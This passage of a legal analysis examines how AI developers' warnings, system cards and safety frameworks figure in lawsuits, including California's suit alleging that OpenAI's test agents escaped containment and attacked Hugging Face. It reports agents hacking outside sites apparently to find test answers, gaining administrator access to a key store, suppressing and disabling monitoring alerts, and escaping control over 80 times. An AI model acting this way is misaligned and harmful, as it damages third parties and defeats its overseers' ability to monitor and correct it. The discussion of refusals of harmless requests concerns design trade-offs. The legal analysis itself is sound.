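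A candid system card would not necessarily defeat a claim of misleading advertising. In *Williams v. Gerber Products* (2008), a case about fruit snacks, the Ninth Circuit held that shoppers need not check the ingredients list to correct a misleading impression from the front of the box. A court might treat a system card like the ingredients list. If OpenAI had reported a model's error rate in the card and then advertised the model as reliable, the card would also help to prove that OpenAI knew the model was less reliable than advertised.

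Florida also alleges that ChatGPT has aided mass shooters. OpenAI has answered a similar accusation in a federal suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University by arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports a victim's widow's reply that the First Amendment does not protect the company.

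### Whether a model is a product

Product liability claims fail if the court decides that the defendant did not sell a product. In *Garcia*, the defendants called Character.AI a service. They also objected that software is not a tangible good, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*.

Courts generally do not treat words, images or ideas as products. Conway cited a case lost by a mother who blamed a video game for inspiring a player to stab her son. But a Florida trial court had treated the Lyft app as a product when a plaintiff claimed that its design had distracted a driver. Conway likewise held that Character.AI was a product insofar as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app rather than from ideas or expressions within it. The alleged defects included the characters' human mannerisms and the lack of age checks or any way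 to exclude indecent content.

That distinction would be hard to apply if a model gave a criminal instructions for making a toxin. The developer would say the information caused the harm, and the victim would blame a missing filter. Conway's reasoning favors the victim, because she thought the harmful conversations were "only possible because of the alleged design defects". Another judge might still treat the claim as one about words.

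Conway's ruling covered an app, not the underlying model, but she let Garcia pursue Google as the maker of a component. Garcia had alleged that Google contributed technology to the app and took a substantial part in integrating it, and that the model's human-like behavior made the app defective. A developer that works closely with another company to build its model into an app could face the same claim.

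### Safer designs

In many states, a plaintiff who claims a design was defective must identify a reasonable alternative, meaning a safer version the company could have sold at an acceptable cost. Florida and California also allow the consumer-expectations test, but a feasible alternative makes the case easier there too.

With a chatbot, the alternative design is usually a safeguard. The Raines say that ChatGPT already refused requests for copyrighted text, and argue that OpenAI could also have made it shut down conversations about suicide. A system card could support this argument if it showed that another version of the model handled such conversations better. That version would need to have been feasible before the injury, because a safeguard that engineers developed a year later proves little about what the company could have done at the time.

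System cards can also help the developer because they often report how frequently a model refuses harmless requests, one of the drawbacks of a stricter filter. If a chatbot ended every conversation about suicide, some people looking for help would not get it.

The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs instead compare older and newer versions of ChatGPT, saying that updates in fall 2025 made it easier for Van Rootselaar to get violent content. OpenAI disputes this, saying that she complained about the newer versions and that her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%. Safety tests of the old and new versions would be directly relevant to that dispute, whether or not OpenAI had published them.

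### Whom a system card warns

Under the Florida rules Conway applied, a plaintiff who did not read the label, or who already knew of the danger, cannot blame the injury on a missing warning. Garcia alleged that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known how dangerous it was. The defendants wanted her to show that she usually read software warnings or restricted her son's use of technology, but Conway did not require that.

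A developer might argue that its system card described the danger and that the parents failed to read it. That defense would work only if the card was an adequate warning. Developers write system cards largely for researchers, policymakers and other technical readers, and a parent has no reason to look for one before letting a child use a chatbot. The company could instead put a plain warning on the sign-up screen at almost no cost. Even that warning might not be enough if the chatbot contradicts it. Character.AI displayed a reminder that everything its characters said was made up, but Garcia alleged that many of them insisted they were real people.

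The law sometimes lets a company warn someone other than the person at risk. Drug makers, for example, usually warn doctors, who decide what to prescribe. In *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), another asbestos case, the Supreme Court of California held that a supplier can satisfy its duty by warning the company that buys its material, if the supplier reasonably relies on that company to pass the warning on. A developer that sells access to its model to the maker of a tutoring app might be able to use a system card this way. The rule fits ChatGPT poorly because OpenAI offers ChatGPT directly to the public, and the researchers who read its system card do not decide which teenagers use it.

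A product warning would not have helped the people who died in Tumbler Ridge, because they were not the ones using ChatGPT. The duty to warn that their families allege is a duty to tell the police about a particular user. Publishing a system card would not meet that duty, but a published policy on threats could still be relevant to the suits. In August 2025, two months after it banned Van Rootselaar's first account, OpenAI wrote that it "may" refer users to the police if its reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. The plaintiffs can compare that statement with how OpenAI handled the second account, although "may" gives the company wide discretion.

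### Extinction warnings in an injury trial

If Character Technologies had written on its website that AI might cause human extinction, the statement would not have protected the company, because Garcia would have learned nothing from it about the danger to her son. It would not have helped her much in court either. She needed to show that the company knew a teenager could become dependent on a chatbot, and a belief that AI might cause extinction does not prove that.

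If Garcia had offered such a statement at trial, the judge could have excluded it as irrelevant or unfairly prejudicial. It might have led jurors to punish the company for putting humanity at risk instead of deciding whether its app needed an age check.

Plaintiffs would have a better chance with narrower parts of these documents. They could argue that a frontier safety framework proves the company knew how to test for dangers and build filters, but concentrated on pathogens and neglected the risk of suicide. A judge might admit the pages on testing and exclude the predictions. If a company's witness tells the jury that safety comes first in every release, the judge is more likely to let the plaintiff's lawyer question the witness about what the company has written elsewhere.

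None of these suits involves harm on the scale that frontier safety frameworks address. Tumbler Ridge, with eight deaths, is far below it. In a suit over a pathogen made with a model's help, the developer could hardly call its risk assessment irrelevant, because the assessment would describe the kind of harm that occurred. But the developer could still argue that it had no duty to protect strangers from a criminal, and that its model's answers were protected speech. If higher courts accept those arguments in the shooting cases, the same arguments could also protect a developer that had published a prediction of such an attack.

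## California v. OpenAI: past warnings and safety assurances used in one complaint

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over damage that the company's own test systems did by hacking. OpenAI's arguments in the shooting cases, that it had no duty to protect strangers from a criminal and that the First Amendment protects conversations with a chatbot, do not fit these facts. The state relies heavily on OpenAI's public statements. It cites the company's years of warnings about AI cyberattacks to show that OpenAI should have expected one, and it calls the company's assurances about safe testing deceptive.

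### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks with little human direction) attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The agents ran on experimental models whose hacking abilities OpenAI was testing, and were supposed to stay inside OpenAI's research environment. According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted news report on the complaint, the state counts about 700 attackers and 17,600 separate actions over two and a half days. OpenAI has said that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

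Hugging Face concluded that the agents had probably been looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. The agents accessed five customer datasets but no other customer-facing models or data, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). A suit for compensation on those facts might have been small, but the state is more concerned with what could happen in a future incident.

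### Warnings and foreseeability

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it alleges, OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous. To show that OpenAI knew the danger, the state alleges that the company has been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade.

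OpenAI's warnings go back at least to February 2018, when some of its researchers helped write *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report predicting that AI would make cyberattacks cheaper and easier to carry out on a large scale. The company's frontier safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, has included cybersecurity among its main risk categories since its first version in 2023.

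The 2018 report was mainly about people misusing AI, but nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI had certainly predicted that AI systems would break into computers, but it may not have predicted that models under test would attack another company to do better on the test. This distinction probably won't help OpenAI much, because foreseeability concerns only the general kind of harm. OpenAI called the attack "unprecedented" when announcing it, but the first accident of its kind can still be foreseeable.

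The state also makes narrower allegations, which would carry more weight if it can prove them. It alleges that OpenAI knew its models could behave destructively and deceptively to complete a task, and that during testing, the company deliberately left out or removed safeguards that it builds into its public models. The state adds that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that agents had left the test environment and were misusing other people's resources.

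A developer can have a good reason to remove a model's safeguards during a test, such as finding out the worst the model could do. The state has a stronger argument about monitoring, because OpenAI could have watched its agents more closely without changing what the test measured.

The difference between "ignored" and "missed" could also decide how blameworthy OpenAI looks. If employees saw the signs and did nothing, the company had actual knowledge that its containment was failing. If nobody noticed them, the state can argue only that OpenAI should have known. Attorney General Rob Bonta was less careful in his newsletter six days after filing the suit, writing that OpenAI "disregarded red flags", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI's internal logs and messages might show which happened, but a warning from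 2018 can't.

The complaint also quotes current and former OpenAI employees who see a "meaningful risk" that rapid progress in AI will soon lead to "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". The state uses the quotation to explain why the problem is urgent rather than to prove that OpenAI expected this attack. The quotation might not be admissible against OpenAI in any case, because the company probably did not authorize these people to speak for it.

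An OpenAI spokesperson said the suit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). This argument could hurt OpenAI on foreseeability, because a careful developer would expect a problem that the whole industry has identified.

The reply is more useful on whether OpenAI took reasonable care. Johnson (2026) notes in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* that evaluators such as METR have told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test, or on prompts to restrain them. If that is normal practice, OpenAI can say it did what other developers do. The state can cite *The T.J. Hooper* in response, in which Judge Hand held that a whole industry can be careless. Neither point matters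 much to the deception claim, since other companies' lapses would not make OpenAI's statements about its own testing true.

### Assurances and deception

The state alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured the public that it had appropriate safeguards throughout development, including robust monitoring and "sandboxes", isolated test environments secure enough to keep a model from causing damage outside them. The state claims that these assurances misled customers and the public, and that OpenAI did not follow its own internal policies.

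Headwaters Wire reports that the state alleges OpenAI never implemented the continuous, robust monitoring that its Preparedness Framework, one of the documents at issue, calls for. OpenAI could dismiss "robust" as puffery because the word is vague, but a court can check whether the monitoring was continuous. OpenAI's logs should show when it was running and which agents it covered. OpenAI might reply that the framework describes a goal, or that the monitoring commitment does not extend to experimental models in a research environment. Much would then depend on the framework's exact wording.

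The state's best evidence may be OpenAI's own account that hundreds of agents attacked another company for more than two days and that OpenAI learned of it from the victim. If that account is accurate, OpenAI will struggle to persuade a judge that it was monitoring the agents closely. But a safeguard can fail even when a company has described it honestly, so the state has to show that the description was misleading when OpenAI published it, or became misleading while OpenAI continued to rely on it.

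Under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), the state only has to show that the statements were likely to deceive members of the public. Unlike a private plaintiff, it doesn't have to find a customer who read the framework, believed it and lost money.

OpenAI could argue that its writing about safety contributes to public debate and therefore deserves more First Amendment protection than advertising. Nike made a similar argument in *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), after a consumer sued it over press releases and letters defending conditions in the factories that made its shoes. The Supreme Court of California treated the statements as commercial speech because Nike was making factual claims about its own operations to potential customers. A claim about how OpenAI monitors its own tests looks very similar. A forecast of what AI in general might do is much less like advertising, so the First Amendment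 probably protects developers' warnings more than their assurances.

The state's two uses of OpenAI's statements are somewhat in tension. OpenAI could argue that people who had read its warnings about dangerous models would not have believed that testing them was risk-free. But the assurances were about what OpenAI was doing to manage the dangers it had warned of. If a factory owner tells the neighbors that a chemical is explosive but locked in a bunker, and the bunker is unlocked, the assurance is still false, and the warning probably makes the neighbors care more about whether the bunker is locked.

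The UCL also covers "unlawful" and "unfair" practices, even when they involve no misleading statement. A plaintiff can base an "unlawful" claim on the violation of another law. If OpenAI broke another law by letting its agents attack Hugging Face, the state could seek UCL penalties for that violation even if everything OpenAI published was true.

### Public nuisance and the lead-paint case

The state's other theory is public nuisance, which Florida also uses in its suit over ChatGPT. California's Civil Code defines a nuisance to include anything that harms health or interferes with the comfortable enjoyment of life or property. A nuisance is public if it affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. The state must prove that OpenAI caused a substantial and unreasonable interference. Courts judge reasonableness partly by weighing the social value of the defendant's activity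 against the harm.

OpenAI can argue that an attack on one company, which accessed five customer datasets, did not interfere with the public. The state answers that any product or service that relies on a computer or an internet connection could be at risk the next time OpenAI loses control of its agents. The nuisance claim therefore rests largely on the risk of future harm. Courts have sometimes ordered people to move gunpowder out of a town before any explosion, but the danger of gunpowder is much easier to prove than that of a future AI model.

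The most important California precedent on hazardous products is *People v. ConAgra* (2017). Ten cities and counties sued the makers of lead paint, which had poisoned children in older houses. The companies had sold the paint decades earlier and had no control over the houses. The California Court of Appeal still held three of them liable, because they had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous there. Selling the paint or failing to warn about it would not have been enough.

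The trial judge ordered the companies to pay $1.15 billion into a fund to deal with the paint. Liability required promotion, and the Court of Appeal found no evidence that the companies had promoted lead paint for interiors after 1950, so it limited the fund to houses built before 1951. The companies eventually settled for $305 million.

*ConAgra* depended on the same combination of knowledge and public statements that California alleges against OpenAI, but the paint companies had promoted the dangerous use of their product, while OpenAI told people that its tests were safe. OpenAI's advertising did not lead any customer to release an agent on Hugging Face. A closer parallel would be a suit over a harmful use of a model that OpenAI had promoted to customers while knowing of the danger.

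California may not need to prove promotion. The paint companies' advertising mattered because other people had applied the paint and owned the walls. OpenAI created the agents, ran the tests and chose the safeguards, so the state can argue that the company caused the nuisance directly. The company's knowledge would still help to show that its conduct was unreasonable, but the state might need to show only carelessness.

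Other states have been less willing to use nuisance law this way. In 2008 the Supreme Court of Rhode Island threw out a verdict against lead-paint makers. It held that lead in private homes did not interfere with a public right, and that the companies no longer controlled the paint when it harmed children. A judge who followed this reasoning might not accept that a break-in at a private company's website violates a public right. OpenAI would have a much weaker argument that it lacked control, since the agents were on its own systems and it could have shut them down.

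### What the state wants

The state asks for an order ending the nuisance, an injunction against further violations of the UCL, and civil penalties. It also asks that OpenAI return any money it obtained improperly and give up any profits from the alleged violations. It does not ask for damages. *ConAgra* illustrates the difference between ending a nuisance and paying damages, because the money in that case was for making houses safe in the future, not for compensating children who were already ill.

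Xinhua reports that the penalties would be $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The defendants are OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and its business arm, OpenAI Group PBC. How much they might owe depends on what counts as a violation:

| If the court counts | Number of violations | Maximum penalty per defendant |
|---|---|---|
| Each loss of control the company has admitted | 80 | $200,000 |
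| Each of one million customers who received a misleading assurance (a hypothetical number) | 1,000,000 | $2.5 billion |

A court could plausibly count violations by customer or by communication. In 2022 the California Court of Appeal upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had counted hundreds of thousands of misleading communications and imposed a $1,250 penalty for each. A judge can set penalties well below the maximum, and must consider how serious the misconduct was and what the defendant can afford. But a misleading assurance can reach far more people than a failed test does, so publication could account for most of the penalties in a case like this.

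OpenAI's publications after the attack may matter more to the injunction than its old warnings. A court has little reason to prohibit conduct that has stopped and is unlikely to resume. OpenAI can point to the detailed technical and independent reports it has published, and Xinhua reports that the company also promised more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring. On September 25, OpenAI also announced a pause in training its most capable models, though Headwaters Wire reports that the pause ended on October 1.

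The state uses OpenAI's later publications to argue that the danger remains. Boone reports that the state cites a disclosure from early October that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. It also cites a research report from a month later, in which OpenAI found that more capable models are harder to supervise. These documents can't show what OpenAI knew in July, but they are relevant to whether the problem is over. A developer that reports candidly on an unsolved problem after an accident may therefore help a government get an injunction.

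### Eighty losses of control and a disputed subpoena

According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists other targets named by the state, including RubyGems, a software code repository, and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. In one incident, agents gained administrator access to the OpenAI system that stores its passwords and keys. In others, they reached employee records at outside organizations.

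If OpenAI discovered any of these incidents before July, that would be much better evidence of foreseeability than anything it wrote in 2018, because it would show that OpenAI knew the test environment was already failing. If an incident happened before July but OpenAI discovered it only in August, it would show poor monitoring, but not that OpenAI knew about the failure.

Xinhua reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the incidents. That disclosure was a half-truth if OpenAI presented the 27 as the full count while knowing of more than 50 others. OpenAI has a better defense if it presented them as the cases it had confirmed so far, or if it used a narrower definition of losing control. Companies that publish incident reports should therefore say how complete they are.

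Bonta served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena on September 30. The state alleges that OpenAI answered with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. It also alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI told Boone that it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to do so.

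Publishing reports about an incident does not excuse a company from answering a subpoena about it. Investigators want the records behind a published account to check whether it is complete. OpenAI may have legitimate reasons to withhold some records, such as legal privilege or the danger of revealing how the attacks worked, but it would normally have to explain those reasons to a judge if the state went to court to enforce the subpoena.

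The state could sue before it had those records partly because so much was already public. A defendant in California normally has 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint, so OpenAI's formal answer was not due before mid-December. At least eight other states had already sued OpenAI, but their suits concern ChatGPT's effects on users.

### The earlier suit by LASST

Before California sued OpenAI over Hugging Face, the legal nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) had sued in the same court on September 29. LASST alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer crime law by knowingly accessing Hugging Face's systems without permission, or causing its agents to do so. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that LASST wants the court to prevent further attacks. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit",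 according to *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

LASST relies on a California statute, in force since January 1, 2026, that bars companies that develop or use AI from defending themselves by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, so a developer's earlier warnings may matter more now that the autonomy defense is unavailable.

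For the computer crime claim, however, LASST must prove more than foreseeability, because the law requires OpenAI to have acted "knowingly". OpenAI's public warnings show that it knew AI could be used for hacking, but not that it knew its own agents were inside Hugging Face. OpenAI says it did not find out until Hugging Face told it. LASST alleges that the company already knew hundreds of agents were out of control, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. LASST would need internal records or testimony to prove that.

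LASST may also have trouble showing that it is entitled to sue. The computer crime law lets owners of computers or data sue if they suffered a loss, and the main victim was Hugging Face. The Attorney General does not have this problem, because the UCL and the nuisance statutes authorize him to sue on behalf of the public.

### If OpenAI had published nothing

If OpenAI had never published a warning, a safety framework or an incident report, the state would still have had a case over the same attack, but it would have been a different case.

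| Allegation | Other evidence available to the state | Effect of OpenAI's silence |
|---|---|---|
| The agents attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face's own investigation | Little or none |
| The attack was foreseeable | Warnings from other developers and researchers; earlier incidents; OpenAI's internal test results | Harder to allege at first, but perhaps not much harder to prove |
| OpenAI misled the public | Advertisements and private assurances, if there were any | Most of the claim disappears |
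| OpenAI lost control more than 80 times | Its admission to investigators | None |
| The danger continues | Internal records and expert witnesses | Harder to prove before discovery |
| OpenAI withheld information | The subpoena and OpenAI's answers | None, and the secrecy might look worse |

Without the old warnings, the nuisance claim would be largely intact, because OpenAI's agents would have done the same things. The warnings are convenient evidence of foreseeability, but OpenAI could hardly deny knowing that its models might hack something when it tested them for hacking ability.

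If OpenAI had stayed silent, the deception claim would lose most of its support, along with any penalties based on how many people OpenAI had misled. But a developer is unlikely to stay completely silent, because business customers ask how a supplier handles security and California now requires large developers to publish a safety framework. OpenAI also made commitments directly to the state when Bonta allowed it to restructure in 2025. It signed a binding agreement that required an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarizes a Politico report.

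Besides staying silent, OpenAI could have avoided the deception claim by telling the public that it did not watch every experimental agent continuously, if that was the case. The admission would have helped the state argue that the testing was careless, but it would not have been deceptive. Closer monitoring would have made OpenAI's assurances more accurate and might have stopped the attack before Hugging Face noticed it.

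## The nonprofits' suit against five developers: warnings as grounds for an injunction

Four days before California sued OpenAI, four nonprofits asked a San Francisco judge to stop OpenAI and its main competitors from developing more capable AI. The nonprofits mostly agree with the developers' warnings about catastrophic risk, and argue that companies that believe those warnings should not be allowed to continue this development. They do not need to prove that the developers misled anyone about the risk.

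### The complaint

Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI filed the suit on November 12, 2026, against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies. Their lawyers include Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, and a lawyer from LASST, the nonprofit that sued OpenAI in September over the Hugging Face attack.

Irreplaceable Education Fund et al. state their premise early in the *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*: "Defendants tell us" that the technology poses catastrophic risks, including AI-driven cyberattacks and bioweapons. The nonprofits add that the defendants "are not wrong" and quote several kinds of statement.

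| Type of statement | What the nonprofits cite | Defendant |
|---|---|---|
| Probability estimate | Dario Amodei's chance of about 25% that the future of AI goes "really, really badly" | Anthropic |
| Public remarks | Sam Altman's 2015 prediction that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world" | OpenAI |
| Public remarks | Elon Musk's comparison of AI development to "summoning the demon", and his later warning of "civilization destruction" | SpaceX |
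| Public remarks | Mark Zuckerberg's view that superhuman AI raises "many important concerns", including whether humanity keeps control | Meta |
| Blog post | Altman's description of superhuman machine intelligence as probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence | OpenAI |
| Senate testimony | Amodei's 2023 warning about a large-scale biological attack | Anthropic |
| Safety research | A Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity" | Google |
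| Securities filing | Anthropic's amended prospectus, on whether insurers could cover a catastrophe | Anthropic |

Anthropic filed the amended prospectus on November 10, so the nonprofits were quoting it in court two days later.

Some of these statements are weaker evidence than they look. Altman published his blog post in February 2015, ten months before he and others founded OpenAI, so it can hardly be an admission by OpenAI. It could still help show what the company's chief executive believed.

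In an injury suit, a plaintiff can use a warning to show that a company knew about a danger. The nonprofits are asking a judge to prevent future harm, so the judge has to decide how likely that harm is, and it also matters whether the warnings are accurate. The judge would want to know how Amodei arrived at 25%, which a one-line quotation doesn't explain.

According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), the nonprofits want an order barring the developers from developing or deploying systems more capable than the best ones they had on the day of filing. The order would also bar them from letting AI systems autonomously conduct or direct research into more capable ones. The developers could apparently keep selling their existing models.

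Meta declined to comment and the other companies did not immediately respond, according to *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic hit with lawsuit seeking halt to frontier AI development* (2026), a Reuters report in Tuoi Tre News. Lawyers were skeptical of such a suit before the nonprofits filed, judging by the Law360 headline *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon? Not So Fast, Attys Say*.

### Lost money or property

Unlike California's Attorney General, a private plaintiff under the Unfair Competition Law (UCL) must have lost money or property. Voters added that requirement in 2004 to stop lawyers from suing businesses that had harmed none of their clients. The complaint begins with incidents that happened to parties other than the nonprofits. AI agents allegedly tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, got into an Australian government healthcare database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia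 police.

ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports the plaintiffs' claim that the threat from each company's models forced the nonprofits to divert resources from other planned work.

The nonprofits have a good precedent for their standing to sue. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the Supreme Court of California let a doctors' association sue an insurer over a policy on referrals, because there was evidence that the association's staff had spent 200 to 250 hours responding to the policy. Under that ruling, an organization can sue if it spends resources responding to unfair competition that threatens its existing mission, not counting money it spends on the lawsuit.

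The developers will probably argue that the Alliance for Secure AI exists to work on AI risk, so it was only doing its job. Irreplaceable would have a stronger claim if it could show which other projects it gave up. The nonprofits must also connect the spending to the practices they call unlawful. If a group spent money because an executive predicted a catastrophe, a developer could say that the group was responding to the prediction, which was legal. The nonprofits' best answer is that the executives were predicting the effects of what their own companies were building.

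An earlier suit failed at this stage in federal court. Tamlyn Hunt, a Hawaii lawyer and AI safety advocate, had tried to get AI laws through the state legislature, but the proposals died soon after legislators introduced them, he wrote in Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*. He then sued OpenAI, representing himself and alleging that it had abandoned its safety efforts, according to MLex's *Attorney alleging OpenAI abandoned safety efforts says US states can regulate AI* (2025). He wanted a judge to keep the company's products out of Hawaii until it adopted certain safety measures.

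OpenAI replied that Hunt had not alleged a sufficient injury, and that nuisance law does not cover "potential and abstract harm" from a lawful product, as quoted in MLex's *OpenAI seeks to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments* (2025). The US District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed the complaint in *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025). Midpage's summary of the order, *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), explains that Hunt had no standing to sue because his expertise in AI safety did not give him a personal stake. The court permanently rejected his claim under Hawaii's public trust doctrine, which binds the state rather than private companies, but let him rewrite his claims for nuisance, defective design, negligent design and failure to warn. Hunt did so and asked for a restraining order against OpenAI. On October 9, 2025, the judge told the company to respond, according to Mealey's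 *Judge Wants OpenAI's Response To Motion For Restraining Order* (2025).

Hunt's allegations of broken commitments did not help him, because a judge considers what the defendant promised only if the plaintiff has standing. The nonprofits have chosen a more favorable forum, California state court. The US Supreme Court held in 2024 that a group does not gain standing in federal court merely by spending money to oppose the defendant's conduct, but that rule does not bind California's courts, where *Aetna* is the leading authority. The nonprofits can also point to actual break-ins, which make the danger less speculative than it seemed in 2025, although a break-in at an Australian healthcare database caused Public Citizen no loss.

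### What makes the practices unlawful

Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the nonprofits call unlawful. An "unlawful" claim has to rest on a violation of some other law, and for this the nonprofits argue that the developers have created a public nuisance. Public nuisance could in principle cover all five practices, but each practice presents its own difficulty.

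| Practice | Main difficulty for the nonprofits |
|---|---|
| Recursive self-improvement (AI systems improving AI systems) | No California statute specifically prohibits it |
| Developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence | Again no specific prohibition, and experts disagree about what the terms mean |
| Deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks | California requires developers to disclose how they manage such risks, but does not ban the systems |
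| Deploying systems that hack other people's computers | The computer crime law covers hacking, but only if the developer acted knowingly |
| Deploying systems that can escape their developers' control | A system that could escape may never do so |

The claim about hacking is the most conventional. The claims about self-improvement and superintelligence depend almost entirely on nuisance. A private plaintiff suing over a public nuisance must show a special injury. The nonprofits may be able to avoid this rule by using public nuisance as the underlying violation in a UCL claim, since it is also a crime in California.

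In *Sierra Club, Inc. v. Exxon Mobil Corporation* (2025), environmental groups combined the same two theories, alleging that Exxon had created a nuisance by promoting plastics as disposable when they were not. The US District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed part of the case and let the rest continue. The groups were suing over a false reassurance, which resembles the lead-paint makers' promotion of a product they knew was dangerous. The AI nonprofits instead quote executives who described the danger. To follow the lead-paint precedent closely, they would also need evidence of how the developers had promoted their models.

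The nonprofits also rely on the "unfair" part of the UCL, according to Hetzscholdt's (2026) commentary on the complaint, *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*. A practice can be unfair without breaking any other law. California courts disagree about the test for unfairness in cases that don't involve competitors. Some weigh a practice's harm against its benefits, while others look for a policy that the legislature has already declared.

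Under either test, the developers cannot win just by pointing out that nobody has banned superintelligence. In *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999), the Supreme Court of California distinguished between failing to prohibit an activity and permitting it. The developers' better argument is that California's legislature has considered frontier AI and chosen to require disclosure.

### Harm that has not happened yet

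The UCL allows a judge to stop a company from doing something unlawful that it only "proposes" to do, so the nonprofits can seek an injunction before a catastrophe happens, but they have to persuade the judge that the threat is real. *The AI x-risk lawsuit waiting to happen*, a forum post by a self-described non-lawyer, explains that this is hard because American law mainly stops people from repeating roughly the same behavior that has already killed someone, and courts are reluctant to speculate about what else might. The post suggests pointing to harms that AI has already caused.

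The nonprofits open their suit with the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. These make it harder to dismiss loss of control as science fiction, but they don't obviously justify a freeze. If agents keep escaping from test environments, a judge could order better ones instead. Hetzscholdt finds the nonprofits' evidence of safety problems substantial but their case for this particular injunction "considerably more difficult". He also thinks they tend to equate not fully understanding a system with being unable to control it. People use aircraft and medicines without being able to predict everything about them.

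The nonprofits could answer that engineers can still fix the next aircraft after a crash. If a harm is irreversible and large enough, it may be too late to stop by the time it becomes probable. The developers' warnings are most useful to the nonprofits here, since a company will have trouble calling the risk fanciful if its chief executive publicly puts it at one in four.

Anthropic could reply, as it might in an injury suit, that Amodei's 25% estimate covers AI as a whole. ABC News reports that he also gave a three in four chance that things go well. A judge deciding whether to freeze development would have to consider the benefits a freeze might delay, so if the nonprofits cite the 25%, they will invite discussion of the good outcome he considers more likely.

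### A judge in charge of technology policy

In the Hawaii case, OpenAI argued that Hunt's grievances were policy issues that a court could not resolve without "subjectively balancing competing society-wide policy interests". The defendants in San Francisco could make the same argument, because California judges can decline to issue a UCL order that would involve them in complicated policy questions. In *Alvarado v. Selma Convalescent Hospital* (2007), for example, the California Court of Appeal left a dispute over nursing-home staffing to the state regulator.

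The freeze would be harder to supervise than nursing hours. A judge would have to define "more capable", choose tests to measure it, and check the companies' unreleased models. The judge would also have to decide whether a new model that was better at chemistry but worse at writing broke the order. Foreign developers would remain free to continue. Tuoi Tre News reports that the Trump administration has declined to regulate AI on a large scale partly because it fears losing ground to China.

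The nonprofits' best reply to *Alvarado* is that nursing homes had a regulator with the power to act. They write that no industry gets "the right to self-regulate" products this dangerous. Courts also shut down dangerous businesses as nuisances long before specialized regulators existed.

Suing all five developers together also answers an objection that OpenAI raised against Florida. In September, Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI said it wanted policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". A company that stops alone may lose customers to its competitors, and companies that agree to stop together risk an antitrust suit. Bot Mutiny mentions a separate lawsuit that accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally agreeing to slow down. A court order would give the developers a legal reason to slow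 down.

Even a sympathetic judge might prefer a narrower order. Florida's proposal would allow development to continue under supervision, and its motion was still pending in mid-November. Eight other states want a court to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values. Such an order would give OpenAI a condition to meet, though deciding whether it had done so would require a difficult technical judgment.

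### Testimony and advocacy

The developers may object that the nonprofits are using protected speech against them. Amodei warned about biological attacks in testimony to the Senate, and the First Amendment protects the right to petition the government. Altman's blog post was advocacy on a matter of public concern. A lawsuit against either man for expressing those views would almost certainly fail.

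However, the nonprofits are suing over what the companies build and deploy. The First Amendment generally allows a court to use a person's words as evidence of what they knew or intended, even if it could not punish them for saying those words. This broadly applies to testimony before a legislature too, though a judge might exclude testimony that added little to the other evidence.

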